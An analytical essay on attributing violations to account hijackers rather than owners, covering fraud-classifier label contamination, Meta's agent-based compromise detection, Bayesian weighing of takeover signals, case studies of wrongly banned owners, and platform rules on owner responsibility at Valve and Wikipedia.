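The classifier agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 99.4% of 1,699 clusters. (Their counts for the three types add up to only 1,668.) The labels were based on the researchers' own reading of the clusters, and no owners confirmed that they had lost their accounts.

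The classifier labels clusters of at least 2,000 users, so a correct label for a cluster can be wrong for some of its members. For example, more than 100 fake accounts helped to start 35% of the hijacking campaigns. The classifier also requires data on who deleted or suspended what, so it can't help a platform with its first decision about an account.

### When past suspensions become labels

Thomas and colleagues also labeled each account, counting it as fraudulent if Twitter had suspended it or if it appeared in even one fraudulent cluster, whatever else it had done. If Twitter had suspended the teacher over a hijacker's links, they would have labeled her a fraudster. This is label contamination, because a label meant to record what someone did partly records what the platform decided.

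A suspension didn't necessarily mean that Twitter thought the owner was guilty. According to the July 2014 version of Twitter's *My account is suspended*, the company might suspend an account for investigation if it suspected a hack. X, as Twitter is now called, still does this and acknowledges that it sometimes suspends real people by mistake.

Nobody has published the number of victims among those 4.7 million accounts. *I'll be back* (Kapoor, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how often suspensions don't last. Of 56,927 accounts that Twitter had suspended around India's 2019 election, 1,626 (2.9%) were active again about three months later. Of these restored accounts, 11.5% were created in the two months before the election, compared with 47.6% of those still suspended and 7.9% of normal accounts. In age, the restored accounts looked much more like ordinary accounts than like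 ones created for a campaign.

But the 2.9% is not an error rate, because some suspensions were temporary from the start and the figure leaves out wrongly suspended owners who gave up. The restored accounts also weren't all hijacked. Their content changed little after they returned, which would be surprising if hijackers had written most of the earlier tweets.

Counts of hijacked accounts can also include rule-breakers. Thomas and colleagues counted 3.7 million users of "gain followers" schemes as victims, 27% of their total. They argued that these users had lost control of what their accounts posted, but accepted that some may have joined willingly. An owner who knowingly lets a service send spam in exchange for followers has given permission, and is closer to a bad-faith user than to a victim.

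Later research has used the same shortcut. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) lists hacking among Twitter's common reasons for suspension, then assumes that all 2,454 suspended accounts in its sample belonged to a political influence operation. That assumption is risky because other researchers had found hijacked accounts on Turkish Twitter. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) handles the problem better. It tests whether hateful tweets predict suspension after accounting for the user's other flagged posts and the account's features.

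A platform's contaminated labels can produce more contaminated labels. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes how a system's decisions can alter the data that later versions learn from. Fraud detection is especially prone to this, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), because nobody verifies the cases that a model flags, and the next model is trained on those flags as if they were correct.

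Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts for fraud, 100 of which were hijacked, and trains a new model on all 1,000. The model learns to classify an old account that suddenly posts scam links as a fraudster's. It then suspends the next victims with more confidence, and their accounts become training examples too. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the test cases come from the same records. A model that correctly cleared all 100 victims would appear to miss 10% of the fraudsters, so it would score worse than one that labeled the victims as fraudsters. To correct this, the platform needs labels from another source, such as confirmed recoveries or an expert review of randomly chosen suspensions.

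### Newer work with expert labels

In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Meta use expert labels to try to separate hijacked advertisers from dishonest ones. They call an account abusive if its rightful owner runs forbidden ads, and compromised if a third party does. The distinction matters because Meta penalizes the owner for abuse but responds to compromise with account recovery.

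Their system starts with an agent, a language model that can call 31 tools to look up details such as the age of a linked website, the payment pattern and the history of whoever created the ad. The agent works through a checklist drawn from experts and reports its findings. The agent also made the decision in the first version, but in the second a separate program made it, using rules and probabilities learned from expert-labelled cases.

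The main test used difficult cases, about 15% of them hijacked. (The paper describes 397 accounts, 60 of them hijacked, but its results count only 50 hijacked accounts.)

| Who decides | Hijacked accounts caught, out of 50 | Other accounts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46 | 138 | 25% |
| Agent's evidence, separate decision program | 33 | 41 | 45% |
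| Trained human reviewers | 26 | about 25 | 51% |

The agent diagnosed hijacking too often, despite instructions to assume there was none without strong evidence. The separate program removed 97 of the agent's false alarms but missed 13 more real victims than the agent did. Palma and colleagues found that the program's overall improvement over the agent was statistically significant, but its small lead over human reviewers was not.

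Even trained people found these cases hard. They agreed with the experts 84% of the time but missed almost half of the hijacked accounts. The experts' opinion is also the only basis for deciding which accounts were hijacked, since the paper reports no confirmation from owners.

Palma and colleagues report that 109 of the agent's 138 false alarms involved a harmless change in content, language or target country, 10 involved abuse, and 10 involved legitimate advertising agencies. These counts contradict their statement that confusing abuse with compromise was the most frequent error. However, they sorted the errors by the agent's own signals, so a dishonest owner whom the agent failed to recognise as abusive could have been counted among the harmless changes.

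Familiar details can be misleading. In one case, a human reviewer cleared an account because an established business was paying for the ads and the linked website was more than a year old. The expert and the new system both classified the account as hijacked because it had no history of advertising and its language and target country had changed together. The ads came from the business's usual creator, which suggested the hijacker was working inside that person's session.

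### Which evidence counts most

A signal helps with attribution only if it is more probable when the account is hijacked than when the owner is responsible. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 10 is useful evidence, but a ratio of 1 means the signal is equally probable in both cases, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

No study has measured this ratio for all the common signals, so the following order, from strongest to weakest, is a judgement based on how easily each could arise in some other way.

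| Evidence | Why it points to a hijacker | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The same scam, from the same source, on unrelated genuine accounts | One owner is unlikely to control them all | The owners joined a spam scheme |
| A new device ends the sessions on the owner's devices | Hijackers want to lock the owner out | A sale, a staged hijack or a lost phone |
| Changed recovery details | They help a hijacker keep the account | A sale, or an owner updating old details |
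| The owner reports the takeover before the platform acts | A guilty owner has little reason to draw attention | A staged hijack |
| Conduct changes abruptly, then returns to normal after recovery | Two people appear to have used the account | A guilty owner stops after a warning |
| A new device or location | Most hijackers use their own equipment | Travel, a new phone or a new employee |

Investigators already look for several of these signals together. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, includes a procedure for handling account takeovers. The agent looks up the user, retrieves the record of password resets and changes to two-step login, and searches for other accounts approached from the same IP addresses.

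That last search can be decisive. In May 2007, a check of technical records linked the takeover of one Wikipedia administrator's account to the person who had hijacked four other administrators' accounts the day before, according to The Signpost's *Compromised accounts* (2007). That pattern would have been hard for any one administrator to fake. A shared payload is much weaker evidence if the account has no genuine history, because networks of fraudulent accounts also post identical messages.

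It also matters which device was used to log out the other. The owner is probably losing control of the account if someone on an unknown laptop logs out the owner's phone, and probably taking it back if someone on the phone logs out the laptop.

An account's age helps to tell a hijacked account from a fraudulent one, but is little help in judging whether a long-standing owner has turned dishonest. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) uses the same clue for websites, classifying a malicious domain as compromised if it was at least three years old when first detected or was among the web's more popular sites. By that test, 10.7% of 1.5 million domains were compromised. Criminals can defeat the test by letting their domains age, a limitation noted in the study, and they can defeat an account-age test by buying an old account.

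Using experts' grades of signals can make alerts more accurate and still leave most of them wrong. CrowdStrike's investigators graded signals from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad", and the company's system combined the grades with an anomaly score. In five months of live use, 23 of the 173 alerts that investigators reviewed were correct (13.3%), compared with 3.7% under the old rules.

### Combining the signals

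Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should move a platform's estimate. It starts with the prior odds, the odds of a hijacking before anyone looks at the signals, and multiplies them by each likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for signal 1 × ratio for signal 2, given signal 1

Suppose that, among accounts flagged for scam links, one is hijacked for every nine whose owners are responsible. A new device is 10 times as likely on a hijacked account as on one whose owner is responsible. Among accounts with a new device, a changed recovery address is five times as likely if the account is hijacked. For an account with both signs, the odds of hijacking are 1/9 × 10 × 5 = 50/9, a probability of about 85%. These numbers are invented, though the prior of 10% is close to the 15% in Meta's difficult cases.

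The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 flagged accounts:

| Accounts with these signals | Hijacked | Owner responsible | Probability of hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| New device | 80 | 72 | 53% |
| New device and changed recovery address | 40 | 7.2 | 85% |

The words "given signal 1" matter because people who buy a new phone often update their recovery details at the same time, so the second signal is less informative once the platform knows about the first. Across all the flagged accounts, a changed recovery address might be 20 times as likely in a hijacking. A platform that treated the signals as independent would multiply by 20 instead of 5 and put the probability of hijacking at about 96%. It would expect about 4% of these accounts to belong to guilty owners, when the true share is 15%.

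This is a practical risk because a common method, naive Bayes, assumes this kind of independence. Meta's decision program uses naive Bayes but also trains it on combinations of signals, which can partly correct the problem. CrowdStrike's formula gives each additional signal of the same grade less weight than the one before.

Account sales cause a different error. Suppose that 50 of the 900 owners sold their accounts to scammers. All 50 accounts show a new device, and 45 also show a changed recovery address. If the other 850 behave as before, about 7 of them show both signals. Both signals now appear on 40 hijacked accounts and about 52 others, so the probability that an account with both was hijacked falls from 85% to 44%. Collecting more signals of the same type won't help much, because a sale also produces nearly all of them.

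### Claims of having been hacked

An owner's claim of being hacked is also evidence, but its value depends on how often guilty owners make the same claim. After a ban, both innocent and guilty owners have a reason to blame someone else. If 90% of hijacked owners and 60% of guilty ones do so, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which raises a 10% prior probability of hijacking to about 14%. If instead 30% of hijacked owners but only 1% of guilty ones report a takeover before the platform acts, the ratio is 30, and such a report raises the probability to about 77%.

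The second ratio would fall if dishonest owners learned that early reports protected them. Evidence from outside the account is harder to fake, such as a phone company's record of a SIM swap or the phishing message that caught the owner. The platform can also check the owner's story against its logs. X's *Help with my compromised account* asks owners who can't log in for the date they last had access. X also warns that a faulty third-party app can cause unexpected posts, so an owner may honestly report a hijacking that never happened.

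A platform that required the usual signs of takeover would reject some real victims' claims. In the example of 1,000 accounts, 20 of the 100 hijacked ones show no new device, perhaps because the hijacker worked through malware on the owner's computer. Another 828 accounts with no new device belong to owners who broke the rules themselves. Only about 2% of the accounts with no new device were hijacked, and a platform that relied on the device record would disbelieve all 20 victims.

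### Dating the takeover window

Once a platform accepts that an account was hijacked, it still has to decide which violations the hijacker committed. The takeover starts when the hijacker gains access, which may be well before the first scam post, and ends when the hijacker loses every means of access. Changing the password may not be enough to end it, and X tells owners to revoke unfamiliar applications as a separate step. Thomas and colleagues found that 70% of the spam from hijacked accounts came through applications.

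They also found that 60% of takeovers lasted one day and 90% lasted fewer than five. But they counted only the dates on which an account posted spam, so these durations are minimums. A hijacker may hold a stolen password for weeks before using it.

The exact start of a hijacking is often uncertain, but the platform can place it between the last action that was certainly the owner's and the first that was certainly the hijacker's. Each violation between those two actions needs its own evidence of who committed it.

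In a hypothetical case, a baker last uses her account on Monday at 18:00. An unknown laptop logs in on Tuesday at 01:40 and connects an application to the account. The baker reports the problem, and at 09:30 the platform ends all sessions and resets the password, but the platform doesn't notice the application until Wednesday at noon. The window therefore runs from 01:40 on Tuesday to noon on Wednesday.

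| Violation | Position | Likely attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: fake customer review from the baker's phone | Before the window | The baker |
| Tuesday, 02:00: scam links from the laptop | Inside | The hijacker |
| Tuesday, 08:00: another fake review from the baker's phone | Inside | Probably the baker, unless the hijacker had copied her session |
| Tuesday, 20:00: scam links through the application | Inside, after the password reset | The hijacker |
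| Friday: scam link from the baker's phone | After the window | The baker, unless there are signs of a new takeover |

If the platform went only by dates, it would clear the baker of Tuesday's fake review, which she probably wrote. An owner and a hijacker can post within minutes of each other, as the Turkish accounts showed, so the platform also has to trace each violation to a session or an application. If the hijacker was using a copy of the baker's own session, the platform may never be able to tell from its records who wrote the review.

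## What a ban does to an owner who was hijacked

If a platform bans the owner for a hijacker's posts, the owner loses the account a second time. Most takeovers on Twitter in 2013 lasted a day, but undoing a mistaken ban can take months. Journalists reported three such cases in 2026, all involving Meta.

### Three owners banned after a hijacking

Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney says her content is family friendly. The New York Times published her story on 21 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), she had sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked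 until the Times intervened.

Jason Keilman fits hearing aids in patients' homes in Michigan and had begun to advertise on Facebook. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Hacked, robbed, then banned*, his records show a suspicious login from another Michigan city on 20 March and one from New York four days later. The hijacker took $950 from his business account. Keilman reported the charge through a bot, the only channel he could find, and Facebook then locked him out and asked him to prove his identity. About ten seconds after he uploaded a photograph of himself, Facebook told him it had closed the account. He appealed and learned that Meta had banned him for life for violating its rules on child sexual exploitation.

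Keilman then paid $15 a month for Meta Verified, a subscription that let him chat with a human agent. He got four different explanations, and on 8 April Meta closed the case. His bank refunded the $950. He eventually got back into his personal account but not his business account. It isn't clear why Meta let him back in, because it promised the television station it would look into the case and then stopped replying.

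Emília Bizzotto, a Brazilian journalist, lost her Instagram account twice after December 2025. Someone had hacked her profile and allegedly used it to distribute illegal content. She went to court and opened a temporary account to document what was happening. Instagram restored the original on 6 July 2026, after a long legal fight and questions from LatAm Journalism Review, which reported her case in *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. Either the legal fight or the questions could have led Instagram to restore it. A court order isn't always enough: a small Brazilian newspaper, which Meta had suspended over job adverts and not because of a hijacking, won an order with a daily fine of 500 reais (about $97) but was still offline weeks later.

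The details of these three cases come mostly from the owners. Keilman's is the best documented because of the login records, but Meta has not published its own records for any of them. News reports also overrepresent owners who interested a journalist. An owner who sent in her documents, was refused and gave up would not appear in them.

### Bans that help the hijacker

A ban can help a hijacker who wants the owner locked out of the account, though it normally hurts one who wants to keep posting. Amelia Smith of STACK Cybersecurity reviewed Keilman's case for the station and consulted another firm. That firm thought the hijacker had probably shared explicit material on purpose, so that Meta's moderation system would make the account impossible to recover.

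That is an inference about one case, but Ben Horin (2023), in *Hijacking and Blocking of Business User Profiles on Meta Platforms*, described about 170 similar complaints to an Israeli hotline since September 2021. In these, hijackers used child abuse or pro-terrorist material to get the owner banned. About 90% of the victims had a business page or an advertising account. Once the owner was shut out, the hijacker had sole control of these and could charge advertisements to the owner's card.

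In such a case, the ban does not stop the harm, because the hijacker has already moved to an asset that the ban leaves open. The ban also locks out the owner, who is the person most likely to notice the charges and complain. If a platform treats the worst content as the strongest evidence that the owner is guilty, hijackers have a reason to post it.

The hotline couldn't get much help for the victims. It had a direct channel to Meta for reporting dangers to users, but Meta's representatives classed these hijackings as financial matters, which the channel didn't cover. Some victims who threatened to sue got their Facebook and Instagram accounts back fairly quickly. This was in 2022, and Meta has since rebuilt its support around an AI assistant.

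### What the owner loses

Stolen money may be the easiest loss to repair. Keilman's bank refunded him, although Ben Horin found that other victims faced charges they could not reverse. Lost business is harder to recover. The owner of a pain-treatment firm told the hotline that all the firm's recommendations were on Facebook and that its advertising sent customers to the three accounts Meta had blocked.

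Even a reversible measure, such as a payout freeze, can cut off an owner's income if the platform doesn't lift it. The Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman (ASBFEO) helps small firms in disputes with larger ones. ASBFEO's *Quarterly Report* (2026) describes a restaurant whose owner gave security codes to a caller posing as a food delivery platform. The real platform quickly froze payouts, which kept more than $46,000 from the scammer. But after the owner secured the account, the platform didn't respond to requests to release the money, and the restaurant ran short of cash. The platform released the money after ASBFEO intervened.

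Owners also lose what they had stored, which for a business can include customer lists, correspondence and transaction records. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments when it examined Meta's bans, and many came from people who couldn't download their content, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. These were banned users in general, not only hijacked ones, but a hijacked owner is likely to be less prepared than someone who knowingly breaks the rules and can save a copy first.

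A ban on one service often spreads to others. About 70% of the Israeli victims also lost WhatsApp, usually one or two weeks after Facebook and Instagram, and often did not get it back when Meta restored the other accounts. One had kept a large amount of correspondence there. Even owners who recovered their personal accounts could not reclaim the advertising accounts and business pages that had been linked to them.

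WKBW's *Niagara County business owner paying the price from hacked Facebook page* describes a business owner in New York State named Miles. She lost access to her company's page, which had thousands of followers, because she could reach it only through her suspended personal account. Someone had changed the name on that account, so when she tried to appeal, Facebook told her she was not the person named on it.

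The reason the platform gives can do more lasting damage than the ban. A neighbour who hears that Facebook banned Keilman for spam will probably think little of it, but an accusation of child sexual exploitation is much more serious for a man who visits patients in their homes. Bizzotto, who works in television and with brands, said she could not put a figure on the harm to her reputation. Even after the platform restores an account, some people who heard the accusation may not learn that it was false.

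Owners may also fear a police investigation, because American law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta doesn't say how many of these concerned hijacked accounts. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists fear of police involvement among the effects of mistaken bans. The published accounts of Keilman's and Bizzotto's cases mention no investigation, so neither seems to have faced one.

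The Board said that a permanent ban can cut people off from vital contacts and damage their social lives, mental health and finances (Arab News, *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans*, 2026). Any banned user can suffer these losses, but a hijacked owner has done nothing to deserve them and has already had their account stolen.

### What other people lose

The hijacker's messages reach people who trust the owner, and some of those people lose their own accounts. Thomas and colleagues traced this through Twitter's follower network in 2013. A user's chance of being hijacked in the same campaign was 0.1% with one hijacked contact and 1% with 20. In 88% of the campaigns, at least some of the victims were connected to each other.

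The researchers concluded that phishing and malware passed from friend to friend, though they allowed for another explanation, that friends tend to use the same websites, so one stolen password list could expose many of them at once. The strongest reason for a platform to act fast is their estimate that stopping each outbreak within 24 hours would have spared the 70% of victims who appeared after a campaign's first day.

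A badly targeted response also harms bystanders. The New England Times (2024) interviewed an Australian marketer named Dean, who managed advertising for other businesses. After hackers took over his account, Meta locked the advertising accounts of all his clients, more than 60 of them, representing around a million dollars in advertising. Their only connection with the hijacking was that they had hired him. The clients also lost the data they had used to improve their campaigns, and Dean said they had never regained access.

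A ban also hurts the owner's audience. Bizzotto had a little over 8,000 followers on the suspended account and about 300 on her temporary one, so most of her readers stopped seeing her work on Instagram. When the account belongs to a local newspaper or a support group, its followers may have no other convenient source for what it posts.

### What the 2014 Twitter study measured

Thomas and colleagues also produced the best-known figures on what happens to victims. Two months after they finished collecting tweets, they looked up the latest tweet of every user they had classified as hijacked and compared the results with those for 500,000 random users.

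| | Hijacked users | Random users |
|---|---|---|
| Tweeted in the last 30 days | 60% | 83% |
| Never tweeted again | 21% | 3% |
| Tweeted fewer than five more times | 40% | 7% |
| Lost followers | 57% | 18% |

The study's summary says that 57% of victims "lose friends", which here means followers on Twitter.

The researchers describe these results as correlations, so the 21% can't be read as the share of victims driven away by a hijacking, let alone by a ban. The two groups also differed from the start. Half of the hijacked accounts had posted fewer than 200 tweets, while the median for other legitimate users was 1,000, and people who seldom tweet are more likely to stop anyway. Some of the lost followers may have been other members of "gain followers" schemes who left once they cleaned up their accounts.

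The figures are even less informative about bans. The researchers counted suspended accounts as fraudulent, so the hijacked group leaves out hijacked owners whom Twitter had suspended. The table therefore mostly describes people who could still use their accounts. The researchers suggest that those who left may not have understood how to recover the account, had no working email address or phone number for the recovery code, or felt frustrated or embarrassed. A ban would add to the confusion about recovery and to the frustration or embarrassment, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

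### What Meta's error rates count

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was moving to AI enforcement. It plans to make the change over the next few years and give less work to outside contractors. According to The Next Web, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about.

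That answer may be accurate, and it makes the five bans weaker evidence against the new tools. But it is little comfort to owners, because Meta will keep banning people with the older tools until it replaces them.

The 13% is relative, so it could mean a fall from 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions to 87, or from 10 to 8.7. Roberts's claim, as reported, also doesn't specify what counts as a mistake. If Meta's reviewers check only whether the content broke a rule, banning a hijacked owner over a real scam link counts as a correct decision.

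Under that definition, both of Meta's claims could be true while more innocent people lose their accounts. Suppose the old system bans 200 owners whose content broke no rule and 500 because of a hijacker's posts. The new one makes 13% fewer mistakes of the first kind, but it also catches 10% more violations, including 10% more by hijackers. It therefore bans 174 owners of the first kind and 550 of the second, which raises the total from 700 to 724.

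| Innocent owners banned | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Content broke no rule | 200 | 174 |
| Hijacker broke the rules | 500 | 550 |
| Total | 700 | 724 |

The numbers are invented, and the result assumes the new system is no better at noticing a takeover. If it recognised just 24 of those 550 hijackings before banning anyone, the total would be back at 700. One example from Meta gives some reason to expect an improvement. In a test Meta describes, its AI prevented a takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer on its own. Meta does not say how often its AI catches takeovers.

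The company's regular statistics have the same limitation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was wrong. These figures cover pieces of content, though, not accounts.

Errors also come in bursts that an average can hide. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate faced restrictions in the autumn of 2026 that Meta blamed on errors in its systems. None of these cases involved a reported hijacking, but they show that prominent users still run into such errors.

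### The missing share

Critics cite a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. It had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026. The signatures are evidence of widespread anger, but they don't show how many signers lost accounts or how many were banned because of a hijacker. Some signers may be supporters who were never banned, and others may have broken the rules. Even if all of them were innocent owners, we would need the total number of bans to estimate how often Meta bans innocent people.

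Neither the petition nor Meta's claims can show what share of banned accounts were hijacked. The summaries of Meta's integrity reports for the third quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026 don't give it either.

In 2024, Facebook and Instagram accounted for 73% of the disputes with technology platforms that Australian small businesses brought to the ombudsman, and nearly two-thirds of those involved hacked accounts, according to AAP's *Small business calls for reboot over big tech disputes*. Hacked Facebook and Instagram accounts therefore made up almost half of all the platform disputes. Some of these owners may not have been banned, and may have complained because the hijacker changed their password. The complaints also leave out cases that Meta solved quickly, because firms tend to go to the ombudsman only after the platform has failed to help them.

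More recent counts cover a wider range of problems. Platform disputes made up about 194 (35.4%) of the 548 cases that ASBFEO took on in the first quarter of 2026. ASBFEO warns that its data show patterns among firms that seek help, not how common a problem is. Australia's telecommunications ombudsman recorded 719 complaints about digital platforms in 2025, up 20%, according to AAP's *Why small business is fighting back against Meta bans*. Most were about access to accounts, and the ombudsman had no power to resolve them. In Germany, the regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in the same year. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that the most common complaint was a restriction without a proper explanation. An owner who doesn't know which post led to the ban may not realise that a hijacker wrote it.

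A platform could estimate for itself what share of its bans fall on hijacked accounts by having experts examine the login and session records for a random sample of bans. If they found 50 hijacked accounts among 1,000 bans, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Meta already has specialists who judge whether advertisers' accounts have been hijacked.

Counting the bans that Meta reverses after a takeover would take less work than the expert review, but it would leave out every victim who failed to prove the hijacking or stopped trying. The expert review would also miss some victims, especially where the hijacker used the owner's session. If a platform published both numbers, outsiders would have a rough lower limit from the reversals and a better estimate from the review.

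## Who should answer for what a hijacker did

A platform that could recognise every hijacked account would still have to decide whether the owner should answer for what the hijacker did. Some platforms hold owners responsible for everything that happens on their accounts. Another view is that owners should answer only if their own carelessness let the hijacker in. A third is that nobody should be penalised for what someone else did.

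### Strict responsibility

The clearest example of strict responsibility is Valve, the American company that runs the game store Steam. Its Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) system checks players' game files for software that gives them an unfair advantage. Under the April 2025 version of Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned*, a VAC ban is permanent and remains "regardless of who was using the account". Valve removes a ban if it finds that the ban was incorrect, but it treats a ban for a hijacker's cheating as correct.

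Valve applies the same rule to game bans in its shooter Counter-Strike 2, according to the November 2025 version of Steam Support's *CS2*. These bans also cover offences such as manipulating one's rank to face different opponents. Valve accepts no appeals and doesn't tell players why they were banned.

A player with a VAC ban can still play alone and on servers that VAC does not protect. But they can't move their games or items to another account, or send items to anyone. A game ban also appears on the player's public profile, according to Steamworks Documentation, Valve's guide for game developers.

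The case for such a rule runs as follows:

1. The owner chooses the password and decides who may use the account, so its security is the owner's responsibility.
2. A ban that no excuse can lift deters cheating better than one that players can talk their way out of.
3. Anyone can claim to have been hijacked, and someone who sold an account can report it stolen.
4. With millions of players, checking these claims would cost too much.
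5. The ban should therefore stay on the account, whoever cheated.

Valve's own explanation relies on the first premise and on "zero tolerance" for cheating, which it considers necessary for a fair game. The other premises are the best reasons a defender could add.

Banning a hijacked account does little to deter the hijacker, who loses nothing of his own when Valve bans someone else's account. The rule can't deter the owner from cheating either, because she isn't the one cheating. It may encourage her to protect her account, but she already has a reason to do that, since a hijacker could take all her games. If the hijacker got in through a mistake by her phone company, being more careful with her password wouldn't have helped.

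However, the rule can deter an owner who plans to cheat and then blame a hacker. Suppose Valve catches half of all cheaters, and a review of hijacking claims would wrongly clear one in 20 of those caught. A cheater's chance of a lasting ban would fall only from 50% to 47.5%. If cheaters learned to fake the evidence well enough that the review cleared half of those caught, the chance would fall to 25%. The deterrence argument therefore depends on how hard it is to fake a takeover.

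Claiming a hijack is easy, so a bare claim made after a ban deserves little weight, but that is a poor reason to ignore login records or a report the owner made before the ban. Valve already presumes theft in another setting. Steam Support tells users that a friend's account that takes part in a scam is "likely stolen", and that reporting it helps Valve lock it until the owner recovers it. Valve may be right to start from different assumptions about cheating, because cheaters probably use their own accounts more often than scammers do, but that doesn't justify refusing to look at the evidence in a particular case.

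The trade in accounts is a better argument for strict responsibility. A sale and a theft can leave almost the same traces, so a player could sell an account to a cheater, wait for the ban, and then ask Valve to return the account with a clean record. A rule without exceptions makes that scheme pointless. It does much less to deter the trade in stolen accounts, because the thief has already been paid and the buyer can buy another account.

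One player described such a case on Steam's forum, in a post titled *(VAC BAN) Eu acabei sendo hackeado e levei ban da VAC*. He wrote that the person using his hijacked account had admitted to cheating and to buying the account on a website. Another user replied that the evidence was irrelevant because Counter-Strike 2 bans are permanent. Nobody has verified the player's story, but if it is true, he was banned for the buyer's cheating, while the thief kept the money from the sale.

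Valve keeps detailed records of every VAC ban and regularly investigates claims of false bans. Finding out who was using the account would take more work than checking whether the software was a cheat, but Valve could limit that work by considering only cases in which its support staff had already confirmed a theft and returned the account.

Some of Valve's other rules spread a ban beyond the account that cheated. In some games, the ban also applies to every account that shares the cheating account's phone number at the time. If a player borrows a game through Steam's family sharing and cheats in it, the lender is banned too. These rules are harsh, but the lender at least chose to trust the borrower, while a hijacked owner never chose to give the hijacker access. Steam Support also warns that hackers may disguise cheats as something harmless to get other people banned, so a stranger can cause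 a player to be banned without taking over the account.

### Responsibility for carelessness

A rule based on carelessness rests on the idea that owners owe other people reasonable care, because a hijacker can use their accounts to hurt others. An owner shares the blame for what the hijacker does only if the owner lost the account by failing to take that care. This gives people a reason to protect their accounts without punishing those who were reasonably careful.

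A platform first has to decide how much care it can expect from users. The June 2024 version of Wikipedia's user account security page said users should have a password of at least eight characters that they had not used on any other website. Most people can manage that, particularly with a password manager. But the page limited two-step login to administrators and certain other trusted editors, and everyone else had to request it. A platform can't fairly blame users for lacking a protection it doesn't readily give them.

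The same standard also can't suit everyone. A company with an IT department should be able to keep track of which employees can post on its account, but a retired teacher may not know that a criminal can copy a login session from her computer.

Even with a clear standard, the platform sees only part of what an owner did. It can check whether two-step login was on and whether a password appears in a known leak. It usually can't see whether the owner wrote the password on a note beside the computer, or how convincing the phishing page was. An owner who knows that carelessness is penalized also has a reason to lie about it.

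Wikipedia's guidance presumes that the owner of an account compromised "for any reason" used a weak password. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't test for carelessness, because a careful owner whose account is hijacked is also presumed to be at fault. After a hijacker seized five Wikipedia administrators' accounts in 2007, one of the owners, KnowledgeOfSelf, said that his password had been strong. According to The Signpost, nobody established how the hijacker got in.

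The presumption is least fair when the platform caused the problem. No password could have protected an Instagram user from Meta's faulty recovery tool. Operators of non-commercial sites make mistakes too. The Signpost (2026) reported that security testing in March 2026 released a computer worm on Meta-Wiki, a site related to Wikipedia, not to the company Meta. If such a worm misused an editor's account, it would be absurd to treat that editor as someone with a weak password.

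Carelessness should also matter only if it led to the takeover. Suppose an owner's password is "password1", but a thief gets in by persuading the platform's support staff to change the email address on the account. The platform shouldn't punish the owner for her weak password, because it made no difference and the platform would be examining her habits only because of its own mistake.

The remaining difficulty is the size of the penalty. Someone who leaves a car unlocked may deserve some blame for its theft, but not a speeding ticket for the thief's driving. Similarly, a player's careless failure to secure her account is a lesser offence than cheating and calls for a different response. The platform could require two-step login before she plays again, or withdraw powers that a hijacker could use to do harm. Wikipedia's guidance allows it to remove administrators' special rights, which include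 blocking other users, after their accounts are compromised, sometimes permanently.

### No sanction without authorship

On the third view, penalizing someone means accusing them of breaking a rule, and it is fair only if they broke it. The platform must therefore establish who committed the violation before it punishes the owner. It can still lock the account immediately, because locking an account doesn't involve accusing anyone.

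Wikipedia comes close to this position in how it treats blocks, which stop an account from editing. Under the April 2024 version of its blocking policy, blocks exist to prevent damage and "not to punish users". The security guidance lets administrators block an apparently compromised account without warning. They will generally not unblock it until they have evidence that only the rightful owner controls it. Once they have that evidence, the reason for the block is gone, whatever the hijacker did.

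The 2007 hijackings show how this can work. Wikipedia blocked the administrator AndyZ on a Monday after someone used his account for vandalism. He proved his identity, was editing again on Tuesday and got his administrator's rights back on Wednesday. KnowledgeOfSelf regained control of his account in about five hours. The Signpost reported that the first four hijacked accounts had weak or insecure passwords, but Wikipedia unblocked all four and restored their owners' rights. In practice, Wikipedia was more lenient towards careless owners than its later guidance might suggest.

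Wikipedia's policy lists both prevention and deterring repeated misconduct among the purposes of a block. The two aims don't conflict here, since an owner who did nothing wrong has no misconduct to repeat. The policy also advises against blocking someone over an old matter once the risk of disruption has clearly ended. Banning an account for a hijacker's actions after the owner has recovered it would be hard to justify as either prevention or deterrence.

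Critics can fairly object that Wikipedia's example doesn't scale. Wikipedia dealt with five well-known administrators and had volunteers who could look into each case. A game with millions of players has to handle claims from strangers, some of whom have a reason to lie.

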